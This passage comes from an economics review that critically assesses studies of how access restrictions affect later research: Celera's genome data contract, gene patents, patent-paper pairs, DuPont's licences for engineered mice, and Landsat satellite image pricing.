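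Williams summarises the results as a loss of 20 to 30 percent. That range fits the diagnostic tests well but is too high for publications, at least when the loss is measured against the average gene's publication count. Celera genes had fewer publications than average to begin with. Given the estimated loss of 0.33 publications per gene, they would have had about 1.57 each without the restrictions, and 0.33 is 21 percent of that.

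### Before and after release

Celera genes may have been less promising in ways that don't show up in old papers. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself over time, using the difference-in-differences regression introduced earlier. The outcome is the number of publications on a gene in each year from 2001 to 2009. The regression replaces $\text{treated}_i \times \text{post}_t$ with an indicator that equals 1 in years when only Celera had sequenced the gene, so $b$ measures the effect of restricting access rather than opening it.

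The estimate of $b$ is −0.109 publications a year, or 45 percent of the average for all genes. A gene's chance of having at least a tentative link to a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower under restriction, which is 22 percent of the average. The publication estimate is well above the headline range. It also looks very large next to the Celera genes' own average of about 0.14 publications a year over the nine years. Taken literally, it would mean the restrictions stopped most research on these genes while they were in force.

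In the event study, publications rise in the first year after a gene's release and stay at the higher level. If scientists had merely held back finished papers until the restrictions ended, a burst followed by a fall would be more likely. Event studies are usually also used to check for earlier trends, but here the period before release is too short to show whether interest in a gene was already growing. Celera's draft came out in 2001, so the data include one restricted year for a gene released in 2002 and two for a gene released in 2003.

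### Genes released in 2002 and in 2003

The cleanest comparison uses only the genes that Celera held. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Both groups were under the same contract and differed only in when the project released them. Old papers on a gene did not significantly predict which group it was in (p = 0.169). This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the timing was random, since a weak relationship is harder to detect among 1,682 genes than among 27,882.

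In 2001, when both groups of genes were restricted, they had similar numbers of publications. In 2002, publications rose for the genes released that year, and the difference between the groups was significant at the 10 percent level. In 2003, publications rose similarly for the other group, and the yearly numbers did not differ significantly after that.

The share of genes with a known link to a trait, however, rose first in the group released in 2002, and the other group never caught up. The two results are consistent because publications per year measure the pace of research, while known links accumulate. Suppose 20 percent of the genes in both groups have a known link in 2001, and each group gains 2 percentage points a year once it is public. In 2003 the groups stand at 24 and 22 percent, and in 2008 at 34 and 32 percent, so the group released later remains a year behind even though research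 on both now moves at the same pace.

Williams tested this by comparing the 2002 group in each year with the 2003 group one year later, and found no statistically significant difference in any year. The data are therefore consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a lasting loss of one year of research. In this example, every discovery still happens, but a year late, so patients would wait a year longer for a diagnostic test.

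The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. The gap in known links is significant at the 5 percent level only in 2007 and 2008, and it isn't significant at the 10 percent level in 2004, 2005 or 2009. Known links are also a less independent measure than they seem, because they mostly record whether anybody has published on the gene at all. In an appendix to the working-paper version, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), Williams notes that genes without even a tentative link have no publications in OMIM, and that nearly all genes with one have some.

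The release dates could also introduce error. Williams took them from RefSeq, a public database that draws on laboratories' submissions and sometimes on published papers. A laboratory already studying a gene could have produced its public record and a paper about it in the same year. Publications would then rise in the year of release, as they do in the data, but the research would have caused the release. Earlier papers on the gene can't rule this out, because the laboratory's interest may have been new. Dates taken from the public project's periodic genome assemblies would probably be less prone to this problem.

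### The number of lost publications

Williams also calculated that if Celera genes had matched other genes sequenced in 2001, there would have been around 1,400 more publications between 2001 and 2009, and 40 more genes with diagnostic tests. This calculation uses raw averages and doesn't adjust for selection. The other estimates imply quite different totals.

| Estimate | Calculation | Implied loss of publications |
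|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 1,682 genes × 0.877 | about 1,475 |
| Controls for earlier papers | 1,682 genes × 0.328 | about 550 |
| Each gene compared with itself | 2,317 restricted gene-years × 0.109 | about 250 |
| Poisson regression with controls for earlier papers | 2,084 ÷ 0.607 − 2,084 | about 1,350 |

The 2,317 gene-years are the sum of one year for each gene released in 2002 and two for each gene released in 2003. In the last row, 2,084 is the number of publications Celera genes actually had, and 0.607 is the rate ratio from a Poisson regression in Williams's appendix.

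The within-gene estimate gives the smallest total because it counts only losses during the restricted years. For the total to reach 1,400, research on Celera genes would have had to stay depressed for years after release. Teams that had settled on other genes in 2001 might not have come back. But the genes released in 2003 soon had as many publications a year as those released in 2002, so at least the second year of restriction had no lasting effect on the publication rate. Much of the raw gap is more likely to be due to selection.

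The controls barely change the Poisson result, which seems to contradict this. But the controls may work poorly in that model, because each earlier paper multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor. That is a bad fit when most genes have no earlier papers and a few have dozens. A loss of several hundred publications is easier to defend than one of 1,400.

Even a correct total would overstate the loss to science if researchers who avoided Celera genes worked on other genes instead. Williams acknowledges this and points to surveys in which biomedical scientists said they changed projects when they couldn't get data or materials. Science would still lose something, since the scientists presumably moved to their second choice, but it would lose less than the full value of the missing papers.

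The estimates also take Celera's existence as given. They compare what happened to the restricted genes with what would have happened if the same genes had been public from the start, for example because the government had bought the data from Celera. Without Celera, the public project might have kept to its slower schedule, and some of these genes would have become available later. A laboratory may instead be choosing between releasing a resource with restrictions and not releasing it at all, in which case the restricted release could be better.

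### Why free academic use didn't prevent the loss

Celera let academic scientists use its data for free, but uncertainty about the contract may have contributed to a fall in publications. Scientists whom Williams asked informally were unsure what it allowed. One didn't know whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their work, since this was the height of the biotechnology boom, and the free terms did not cover commercial use.

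For companies, the obstacle was negotiating a licence. Suppose the drug company Pfizer has an idea for a diagnostic test based on a Celera gene. If the test is worth more than it costs, both companies can gain from a deal. They should agree it before Pfizer spends any money, because once Pfizer has paid for the research, Celera can demand most of the profit. But a study that Williams cites found that chemical and pharmaceutical companies agreed only 23 percent of their licences in advance. One reason is that Celera wouldn't know Pfizer's costs and might ask for too much. Another is that Pfizer would have to describe its idea to Celera, which had its own laboratories and could pursue the idea alone.

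Ownership and restricted access both cause these problems. If these problems were the main cause of the lost research, gene patents should have caused a similar loss.

### Accepted and refused patent applications

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but the application has to describe it. An application for a gene patent must list the exact DNA sequence in a standard format. Since 29 November 2000, the US patent office has published most new applications within 18 months of filing, whether or not it grants the patent. The sequences also went into GenBank, the main open database. Scientists could therefore read the sequence in either case, and granting the patent changed only who owned it.

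Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied ownership separately. They matched the sequences in patent applications to human genes and then counted publications, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for each gene. The full estimates are in their working paper, first issued in 2015 and revised in 2018.

Companies chose to patent the promising genes, which already had more publications between 1970 and 1990, before the patents existed. This selection runs in the opposite direction from the Celera case, and it can make patents appear to help research even if they did not. In a simple comparison, 13.6 percent of patented genes had a diagnostic test, against 6.2 percent of the rest.

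Sampat and Williams therefore looked only at the 15,524 genes that appeared in at least one application filed after the 2000 rule. The patent office granted a patent on 4,858 of them. The other 10,666 appeared only in applications that had not led to a patent. (The office never refuses an application for good; the applicant eventually gives up.) The two groups had similar numbers of clinical trials before 2001 and similar numbers of publications until 1990, after which the genes that would not be patented had slightly more publications.

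The patented genes did not fall behind after 2001, although they should have if ownership discouraged research. By 2011 and 2012, the differences between the groups were small, and the confidence intervals rule out large effects in either direction. The table gives these estimates, and those from a second method, as percentages of the average outcome.

| Outcome in 2011 or 2012 | Accepted against refused (95% interval) | Examiner leniency (95% interval) |
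|---|---|---|
| Any publication that year | −1% (−11 to +8) | −21% (−41 to −1) |
| Any clinical trial that year | −2% (−15 to +11) | −59% (−105 to −12) |
| Diagnostic test available | −8% (−17 to +1) | −15% (−42 to +11) |

Sampat and Williams also report that they can exclude changes of more than 2 percent in publications and trials. This figure comes from regressions of log(1 + publications) and log(1 + trials), and about nine genes in ten had no publications or trials in a given year. With so many zeros, the coefficients don't measure percentage changes, for the reasons Chen and Roth gave. The wider intervals in the table are a better guide.

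Some genes in the refused group may have been covered by older patents. Over the whole period, 7,975 human genes received a patent, but only 4,858 of them did so through applications filed after the rule changed. The other 3,100 or so had only older patents. Some of these probably appeared again in later applications that failed, so this comparison would count them as unpatented. That would make the effect of patents look smaller than it is.

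### Lenient and strict examiners

A patent examiner is supposed to check that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, so genes that pass might differ from genes that fail. Examiners follow the same rules but apply them differently. One person quoted in an earlier study said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". Sampat and Williams used this variation in examiners' leniency as an instrument to deal with the possible differences between genes.

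The method works in three steps:

1. Measure how often each examiner grants patents, using about 14,500 applications that claim DNA sequences. Sampat and Williams calculated leniency from applications on non-human genes, so that the human-gene decisions under study did not influence it.
2. Compare examiners only with colleagues in the same specialist unit and year. Within a unit, supervisors often assign applications by the last digit of the application number, or give the next free examiner the oldest one in the pile. Either rule is close to random.
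3. Divide the difference in later research by the difference in the chance of a patent, the same calculation that Christensen and colleagues used for journals' data-posting rules.

The instrument is clearly relevant, since an application's chance of success is 8.8 percentage points higher when its examiner's usual grant rate is 10 points higher. Lenient examiners did not receive noticeably better applications, as judged by the number of claims and the number of countries in which the company applied. Another study concluded that assignment is not random across the patent office as a whole because some examiners specialise, but Sampat and Williams got a similar first-stage result when they compared examiners within much narrower categories of technology.

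It is harder to be sure that an examiner's leniency affects research only through the grant itself. A lenient examiner may also grant broader patents or decide faster, and either could affect other researchers' work.

Sampat and Williams conclude that neither method shows a quantitatively important effect. The comparison of accepted and refused applications supports this conclusion, but the examiner estimates support it less well than Sampat and Williams suggest. All the examiner estimates are negative, and those for publications and trials are statistically significant. They are also large relative to the average. The method is so imprecise here that the interval for clinical trials includes a fall of more than 100 percent, which is impossible.

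The estimates are imprecise partly because only 1,545 applications cover human genes, and each claims about 190 genes on average. Each gene also appears in about 19 applications, so it may still be patented even if a strict examiner rejects one of them.

The results from both methods are compatible with a fall of about 10 percent in the share of genes with a publication, and a slightly larger fall in the share with a clinical trial. They are also compatible with a smaller effect on publications. It is fair to conclude that there was no large effect, but not that there was no effect at all.

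### Patents on published findings

Murray and Stern had earlier found an effect of roughly this size with a different design in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (2005; journal version 2007). They studied what they call patent-paper pairs, in which the same discovery appears in both a scientific article and a patent.

Their sample was all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999, 169 of which had a matching US patent by October 2003. The patent office granted these patents an average of 37.5 months after the articles appeared. Until then, the owners had no right to enforce, and the office kept nearly all of the applications secret. Scientists could read the articles throughout, so the grants changed ownership without changing access to the published findings.

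Murray and Stern compared citations before and after the patent grant, with a fixed effect for each article and controls for its age and the calendar year. Citations fell by about 9 percent relative to the trend for the other articles. Without article fixed effects, the estimated fall was 15 to 17 percent. Murray and Stern interpret this range to mean that researchers gave up between one in eleven and one in six follow-on projects.

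The pattern across articles partly fits the idea that ownership deters research. Citations fell most for articles with no authors from companies. Murray and Stern suggest that readers expect a company to patent its work but are surprised when a university does. The fall was also larger when the patent cited many earlier patents, which may mean that a user would need several licences. But the fall was no larger for research tools, where critics of patents had expected the most harm.

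Much of the same result could appear if citations to patented articles simply faded faster with age. For their first few years, these articles had 15 to 18 percent more citations than the others, but the lead had disappeared by the fourth and fifth years. The patents, which mostly arrived around then, could have caused this, but findings with an obvious commercial use may also attract attention early and lose it early. To check, Murray and Stern compared patented articles only with each other, based on whether their patents came sooner or later. The estimated fall was similar, at 14 to 17 percent, which makes ageing a less likely explanation.

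They also report that the effect grew to more than 25 percent by four years after the grant. But their citation data end in 2002, so only articles whose patents were granted by 1998 could contribute to that figure.

Murray and Stern present their result as evidence that patents hinder science, while Sampat and Williams present theirs as evidence that gene patents do not. Their estimates are closer than their conclusions, since a fall of 9 percent lies within Sampat and Williams's interval of −11 to +8 percent for the difference in publications between genes in accepted and refused patent applications.

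The two studies also measure different outcomes. Murray and Stern counted citations to a particular article. A scientist who wants to avoid a patented method can often use another one and cite a different article. Sampat and Williams would still count that research if it concerned the same gene. Citations to a patented finding could therefore fall by more than research on the subject as a whole.

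### Disclosure as an explanation

Celera's contract and a gene patent look much alike in economic theory because both let a company charge others for building on its discovery. Sampat and Williams argue that the contract did more damage because patents require disclosure, while Celera limited it.

1. **Under both arrangements, commercial users needed a licence.** This is uncertain for patents. In 1998 the head of biotechnology examination at the US patent office wrote that a gene patent covers any use of the gene. Some lawyers read the claims more narrowly, and courts have ruled on very few of them. If the narrow reading is right, many users never needed a licence, and the patents would have been harmless with or without disclosure.
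2. **Most follow-on research came from outsiders.** Otherwise the owners' own work could have hidden the harm to everyone else. The evidence for this is good, at least for clinical trials: the company behind the patent application ran the trial in only 0.1 percent of cases.
3. **Patent applications made sequences easy to find, and Celera's contract did not.** This is well documented. Sequences from patent applications went into GenBank, whether or not the application succeeded. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its data out.
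4. **Scientists mostly work on genes they can find in open databases.** Fewer of them would then have analysed Celera's genes, and fewer discoveries would have followed. Sampat and Williams call this a natural hypothesis. They cite studies of cell lines and engineered mice in its support, but they did not observe how scientists chose which genes to study.

The argument is plausible, and it explains why academic publications on Celera genes fell even though academics did not have to pay. But it rests on comparing two studies, neither of which varied disclosure alone. The accepted and refused patent applications were equally public, so comparing them can't show what disclosure does. Celera's genes came with a signed contract, a ban on sharing, commercial fees and the prospect of patents, all of which ended or weakened together.

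Patents may have done less harm for other reasons too. Four companies filed 88 percent of the applications on human genes, so anyone who needed several licences had few owners to deal with. Academics can also ignore a patent more easily than a contract they have signed.

Court rulings that invalidate patents provide some further evidence, because users no longer need a licence for an invention that was already public. Sampat and Williams cite a study by Galasso and Schankerman, who found that invalidation did not increase later citations in the field that includes most gene patents. This supports the view that ownership mattered little in that field, though it doesn't show that disclosure mattered a lot.

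If the explanation is right, banning gene patents could backfire. In 2013 the US Supreme Court invalidated some of Myriad Genetics' patents on genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, on the grounds that such patents would inhibit innovation. But Sampat and Williams warn that companies without patents may turn to secrecy or restrictive contracts instead. Celera devised its contract after largely failing to get patents on its genes. Sampat and Williams also caution against applying their result to other kinds of patent. Gene patent applications have to give the exact sequence, while applicants in most fields try to reveal as little as they can.

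A direct test would change disclosure without changing ownership. The 2000 rule on publishing patent applications did this for inventions that never received a patent. A failed application filed just before 29 November 2000 stayed secret, while one filed just after usually became public. Nobody owned the invention in either case, so a difference in later research would point to disclosure as the cause. The researcher would need the patent office's confidential records. Human genes would be a poor subject, because the public project was posting the same sequences by the time the first of these applications was published. Genes from organisms without such a project would work better.

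Celera's customer records would allow another test, because some university laboratories paid for access and others did not. If the main obstacle to research was the difficulty of getting and sharing the data, publications on newly released genes should have risen mainly in laboratories that had not subscribed. If it was Celera's claim on commercial uses, publications should have risen among subscribers too, because release removed that claim for everyone. Subscribers were presumably already more interested in these genes, so the test would have to compare changes in each group's output rather than levels.

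## Entry and diversity: licence changes for engineered mice

A change in the licence terms for some genetically engineered mice made it possible to study who does research and whether it goes in new directions. The economists who studied Celera and gene patents had only counted the research on each gene. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report in *Of Mice and Academics* that cheaper access brought in new researchers and more varied research without reducing the creation of new mice. The detailed estimates below come from a draft with the same title (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009). Aghion (2016) presented the same figures in *Économie de la science*, a lecture given nine months after the article appeared.

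### The mice and DuPont's terms

For most of the twentieth century, biologists who wanted a mouse with a particular disease had to breed one from animals with a natural mutation. These are called spontaneous mice. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, collected such strains and supplied them to other researchers. In the 1980s, three new methods let scientists alter a mouse's genes deliberately:

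- **Knock-out mice** lack a particular gene. Mario Capecchi and his collaborators at the University of Utah developed the method. The university patented it but never enforced the patent, and the Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice at roughly the cost of producing them.
- **Onco mice** carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Philip Leder developed them at Harvard with some funding from the chemical company DuPont, which received an exclusive licence to the patent.
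- **Cre-lox mice** let a researcher switch off a gene in one tissue, such as the liver, and leave it working elsewhere. DuPont's own scientists developed the method, in which an enzyme called Cre cuts DNA at marker sequences called lox.

DuPont required a licence even for academic research on Onco and Cre-lox mice. A university that signed had to report its experiments' progress to DuPont every year and limit the informal exchange of mice. It also had to grant "reach-through" rights, which entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product of the research. The Scientist's *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice* reports that Klaus Rajewsky, who had made a mouse at a European university and never thought of patenting it, had to complete a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for a mouse.

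Very few institutions signed the licence. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months, so many researchers asked a colleague for one instead and risked a lawsuit by using it. Colleagues who had made Cre-lox mice often wanted co-authorship in return. Onco mice were easier to get, because Ken Paigen, the director of the Jackson Laboratory, announced in 1992 that the laboratory would supply them without a licence. No repository supplied Cre-lox mice before 1998.

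The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and on Onco mice in 1999. After that, researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). A separate agreement with DuPont also allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* (1998).

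The new terms still had limits. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) allowed free use of the Cre-lox patent for non-commercial research, but commercial use required a licence. It also barred using Cre-lox to build libraries of altered mouse stem cells. A university that received a mouse from NIH could not pass it on, much as Celera's users could not share its data. This restriction probably did less harm than Celera's, because another laboratory could order the same strain from the Jackson Laboratory if it was stocked there.

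### Why openness might bring new people and new ideas

Cheaper access to one invention could discourage researchers from producing the next. According to what Aghion calls the appropriability view, basic researchers earn less if others can freely turn their results into products, so openness helps applied research but harms basic research. Murray and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that openness also makes it easier to find somebody who will take an idea further. This matters most in universities, where scientists choose their own projects.

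The argument builds on a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) of which research belongs in universities and which in companies. A line of research passes through several stages and produces something of value only after the last one. At each stage, the scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which may advance the line, or an alternative that they find more interesting. The model uses five quantities:

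- $V$ is the value of the finished product.
- $p$ is the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist follows the practical strategy. The alternative never advances the line.
- $\alpha$ is the chance that the scientist prefers the practical strategy anyway.
- $w$ is the wage of a scientist who is free to choose.
- $z$ is the cost to a scientist of following the strategy they like less, measured in money.

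A company can insist on the practical strategy, but it has to pay $w + (1-\alpha)z$ to attract scientists who may dislike the work. A university pays only $w$, but its scientist follows the practical strategy with probability $\alpha$. At the last stage, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{company: } pV - w - (1-\alpha)z \qquad\qquad \text{university: } \alpha pV - w$$

The company's payoff minus the university's is $(1-\alpha)(pV - z)$, so private direction pays only if $pV > z$.

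Suppose $V = 100$, $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.6$, $w = 5$ and $z = 20$. At the last stage, $pV$ is 50, which is above $z$, and the company's expected payoff (50 − 5 − 8 = 37) is higher than the university's (30 − 5 = 25). One stage earlier, success is worth only 37, because the last stage still has to be paid for and may fail. Now $p \times 37$ is 18.5, which is below $z$, and the university's expected payoff is higher, at 6.1 against the company's 5.5. Research should therefore start in a university and move to a company for the later stage.

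Murray and colleagues add openness to this model. With open access, an academic who dislikes the practical strategy on one line may learn about a second line and take it up there. If this happens with probability $\varphi$, the chance that somebody works on the practical strategy rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\varphi$. With $\varphi = 0.25$, it rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example, and the early stage is worth 7.95 instead of 6.1.

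They predict that an access shock will bring in new researchers and start new lines of work, as well as increase work on existing ones. Basic research should gain most where the mice had been hard to get. Applied research should gain most where scientists already had the mice but feared DuPont's claims on their results. The mouse data bear on these predictions but not on the condition $pV > z$, because nearly all of the papers that cite the mice have an author at a public institution.

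### Design and main estimates

Scientists who create a new mouse publish an article describing it, and later users of the mouse normally cite that article. Murray and colleagues collected 2,171 such articles from 1987 to 1998. Of these, 28 described Cre-lox mice, 102 Onco mice, 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 spontaneous mice. The agreements affected the 130 Cre-lox and Onco articles, or 6 percent of the sample, although the draft's text gives the share as about 10 percent.

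The study compared citations before and after the agreements, using the knock-out and spontaneous mice as controls. Its regression resembles the version of Furman and Stern's cell-line regression that includes article effects. It sets aside the year of the agreement and the year after, because new experiments take time to appear in print.

After the window, citations to the affected articles were 30 percent higher than expected, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 47 percent. The gain was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent after that. It was 47 percent for Cre-lox mice and 27 percent for Onco mice.

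Murray and colleagues then divided the citing research into new and old. For example, they counted a last author, usually the senior scientist, as new if that person had never before been last author of a paper citing the same mouse article. The table shows the changes after the window, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| | New to the mouse | Already linked to the mouse |
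|---|---|---|
| Last authors | +38% (21 to 57) | +13% (−4 to 35) |
| Institutions | +27% (15 to 40) | +13% (−1 to 28) |
| Keywords | +26% (10 to 45) | −8% (−20 to 7) |
| Journals | +38% (19 to 60) | +20% (2 to 42) |

Murray and colleagues also report that most of the extra citations came from newcomers. But the average mouse article had 11.7 new last authors a year and only 3.9 old ones, so newcomers would have accounted for three-quarters of the increase even if both groups had grown by the same percentage. The better evidence for entry is that new authors increased by a larger percentage than old ones. However, when they allowed the affected articles to have their own time trends, the estimated gains right after the window fell to 12 percent for new authors and 3 percent for old ones, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

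### Whether new keywords mean new ideas

The literature database, not the author, assigns the keywords. Murray and colleagues count a keyword as new if no earlier paper citing the same mouse article had it. A routine study of liver disease that uses an Onco mouse can therefore add new keywords, even if they have been common in liver research for decades. New keywords are evidence that scientists are using the mouse for something different, but the research itself may not be especially original.

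New keywords rose by 26 percent and citations by 30 percent, so the average citing paper added about as many new keywords as before. The evidence suggests that each mouse was used for a wider range of research because more people were using it, but not that the typical paper covered more new topics. But new keywords usually become rarer as papers accumulate, so a steady number per paper may be a modest sign of diversity.

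The draft's regressions have a more technical problem because they estimate new and old citations together and give each article a single constant for both. That constant can account for differences between articles in total citations, but not for lasting differences in their mix of new and old citations. The problem is easier to see in Murray and colleagues' comparison of citations from basic and applied journals, which used the same method.

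Suppose a typical article has 5 citations a year from basic journals and 5 from applied ones, while a Cre-lox article has 8 basic and 2 applied, both before and after the agreement. The regression takes the even split from the typical articles and sets the Cre-lox article's constant to match its total of 10 before the agreement, so it predicts 5 of each. Because the actual counts after the agreement are 8 and 2, the regression estimates that the agreement raised basic citations by 60 percent and cut applied ones by 60 percent, although neither count has changed.

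After the licence changes, citations for Cre-lox mice rose by 121 percent in basic journals and by a statistically insignificant 7 percent in applied ones. Citations for Onco mice rose by an insignificant 8 percent in basic journals and by 57 percent in applied ones. Murray and colleagues read this contrast as support for their theory, because Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, while Onco users had mainly faced a legal threat to applied work.

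But the contrast could also arise if the two kinds of mice had always appealed to different researchers. About 55 percent of all classifiable citations in the sample came from basic journals. If that share had always been roughly 72 percent for Cre-lox articles and 46 percent for Onco articles, the same gaps would appear. Those shares are plausible, since Cre-lox is a general tool for studying what genes do and Onco mice are models of cancer.

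The same problem probably exaggerates the difference between new and old keywords. When an article has few earlier citations, fewer keywords have already appeared in the papers citing it, so more of the next citing paper's keywords count as new. The affected articles averaged 12 to 15 citations a year, compared with 21 for knock-out articles. This may explain why old keywords appear to have fallen while citations rose by 30 percent. Giving each article a separate constant for each type of citation would correct the problem.

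A chart that the American Economic Association published with the 2016 article provides some evidence that avoids this problem. It shows the rate of new keywords for articles published from 1992 to 1994. After the agreements, the rate kept falling for knock-out mice but rose for Cre-lox and Onco mice. A lasting difference in the mix would not produce a rise at that point. Most of the Cre-lox and Onco articles in the chart must concern Onco mice, since the average Cre-lox article dates from late 1996.

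### Whether knock-out mice are a good comparison

Knock-out mice seem a natural control group. They served similar purposes and were also patented, but Utah chose not to enforce the patent. Murray and colleagues found no significant difference in citation trends before the agreements, though they acknowledge that their year-by-year estimates are imprecise.

The Cre-lox articles have almost no earlier citation trend to check. The draft's summary statistics imply that the 28 articles provide only about 20 yearly citation counts from before the agreement, compared with 196 from after the window. About 11 of the articles appeared in 1998 and have no counts from before the agreement. The 47 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that, without the agreement, citations to Cre-lox articles would have risen and fallen with age as citations to knock-out articles did.

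This assumption is doubtful because Cre-lox was a newer method that could do things an ordinary knock-out could not. Its use might have grown faster even on DuPont's old terms. When Murray and colleagues gave the affected articles a separate age trend, the estimate was only 0.3 percent a year, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.6 to +3.3 percent. A trend of 3 percent a year would add up to 19 percent over six years. With the separate trend included, the estimated gain just after the window fell from 30 to 14.5 percent, and citations then grew by an extra 5 percent a year. Either a lasting effect of openness or the gradual spread of a better technique would produce this pattern.

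Onco mice have a longer citation history, but their gain in citations seems to have begun before the licence change could have caused it. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) gives 1 July 1999 as its effective date, but NIH's signature is dated 18 January 2000. *Nature* reported the news nine days later in Smaglik (2000), *NIH cancer researchers to get free access to 'OncoMouse'*. Few experiments that began after the announcement could have reached print by the end of 2000, yet citations to Onco articles were 19 percent above the expected level over 1999 and 2000, compared with 27 percent afterwards. Unless some researchers who already had the mice became more willing to publish, or expected a deal after the one on Cre-lox, much of the gain probably had another cause.

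Murray and colleagues argue that the timing and scope of the agreements were largely unexpected. But Fenwick's *Managing Innovation* describes four years of negotiations before the Onco agreement, and advisers on cancer research had used their *Joint Recommendations* to ask for a solution to both sets of DuPont patents. NIH sought access to these mice because scientists wanted them. If demand was already growing, the agreements may have followed that growth as well as contributed to it. Even if the exact dates were unpredictable, that would protect the estimates only against short-term changes in demand.

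I would put more weight on the overall increase in use than on its exact size.

### Licence or supply

For Cre-lox mice, the licence and the supply changed at the same time. A researcher who had never signed DuPont's terms could now use the mice legally and order them from the Jackson Laboratory without persuading a colleague to share. The 47 percent estimate combines the effects of both changes.

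Comparing the two kinds of mice might help separate the effect of the licence from that of supply, because the Jackson Laboratory already supplied Onco mice before 1999. The 27 percent gain for Onco mice should therefore come mainly from the licence, and the extra gain for Cre-lox mice from supply. But if the two estimates are roughly independent, the difference between them is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The early rise in Onco citations further weakens the comparison.

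The licence change for Onco mice was also incomplete. Under the memorandum, each university still needed its own written agreement with DuPont. In 2003, The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice* reported that cancer researchers were still objecting to DuPont's claims, including one who called the situation "a terrible thing for cancer research". Removing the restrictions completely could therefore have had a larger effect than this agreement did.

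The Jackson Laboratory's records would allow a better test of whether the licence or the supply of mice mattered more. The licence terms changed for all Cre-lox mice at once, but the laboratory had to acquire and breed each strain before it could ship any. If supply mattered, citations to each strain's article should have risen when that strain became available. If the licence mattered most, citations for all the strains should have started rising at about the same time. The laboratory probably began with the most popular strains, so a researcher would need to compare strains with similar earlier demand or find strains that were delayed by breeding problems.

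### The creation of new mice

If openness reduces the reward for inventing research tools, researchers could use existing mice more but create fewer new ones. The 2009 draft did not address this. In the 2016 article, Murray and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, including, according to the American Economic Association, new Cre-lox and Onco mice.

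This supports openness, but it isn't very surprising. Many of the people who make individual mice are academics like Rajewsky, who work for recognition and did not expect to profit from DuPont's patents. DuPont's restrictions applied to them too, so the agreements also made it easier for them to create mice. Even if weaker rights discouraged some inventors, cheaper access to the methods could have made up for it.

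The appropriability view applies more directly to DuPont, which had paid to develop a general method and hoped to earn money from it. Cre-lox already existed by 1998, so the agreement could not affect the decision to invent it. DuPont also kept its right to charge companies. Its vice president David Block told Russo that the deal was a "role model" for putting inventions into the academic domain while keeping reasonable commercial rights. Free academic access may cost such a company little if most of its revenue would have come from commercial users. A company that releases an AI model under an open licence may give up more if the licence lets competitors use the model commercially.

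Patents provide a little more evidence on companies' behaviour. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010), by the same team as the mouse study, linked 2,711 US patents to Cre-lox mice and 2,605 to knock-out mice. Private patenting did not seem to change after the Cre-lox agreement, but the agreement left companies' terms largely unchanged, so there was little reason for it to do so. To find out whether openness discourages investment in new research tools, economists would need to compare what many toolmakers developed after some lost the right to charge and others kept it.

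## Access that varies by place, date or chance

Economists studying cell lines, genes and mice followed each item over time and counted the research that used it. This shows whether an item became more popular, but not whether its users got more done. Other economists compared the places that scientists study, or followed the scientists themselves, and the choice of unit changes what the estimate means.

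### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat is a NASA program that has taken images of the Earth from orbit since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and forbade buyers to share images. The government took the program back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share them for free. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) calculate that the cost of images for a typical study fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had them. Such a study covers three areas and needs at least two images of each to show change.

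The price fell for everyone at once, so no group of scientists remained on the old terms for comparison. Nagaraj and colleagues compared places instead. Each Landsat image covers a fixed block of land about 115 miles across. They used software to match roughly 24,000 papers to these blocks by the place names in the papers' titles and abstracts. Because of cloud and technical faults, some blocks had many clear images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should matter more where more are available, so they treated the better-covered half of the blocks as the affected group.

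After 1995, the number of papers per block and year tripled in the better-covered half relative to the other half. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about 50 percent, so most of the growth came from more papers on each block studied rather than from more blocks being studied. Highly cited papers rose sixfold, but there was only about one a year for every 500 blocks, so that ratio is probably imprecise.

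Images of the comparison blocks also became cheaper, so the estimate measures how much more the well-covered places gained. It leaves out any gain the two groups shared, and it overstates the total effect if scientists merely switched places. For example, suppose each group starts with 10 papers and two papers move from cloudy places to clear ones. The clear places now have 12 papers and the cloudy ones 8, so the estimated gain is 4 although the total is still 20.

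Anything else that made satellite images easier to use in the mid-1990s, such as cheaper computers, would also have helped the well-covered blocks most. Nagaraj and colleagues found that the number of Landsat papers grew faster than that of more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. This rules out a general rise of interest in certain parts of the world as the explanation, but cheaper computers would also have favored Landsat papers over fieldwork. The effects of further changes to access in 1999 and 2001 are stronger evidence, because a gradual improvement in computers would not produce steps at those dates. The sample ends in 2005, three years before the government put the images online for free, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. The results therefore concern the combined effect of a lower price and the right to share, which were introduced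 together.

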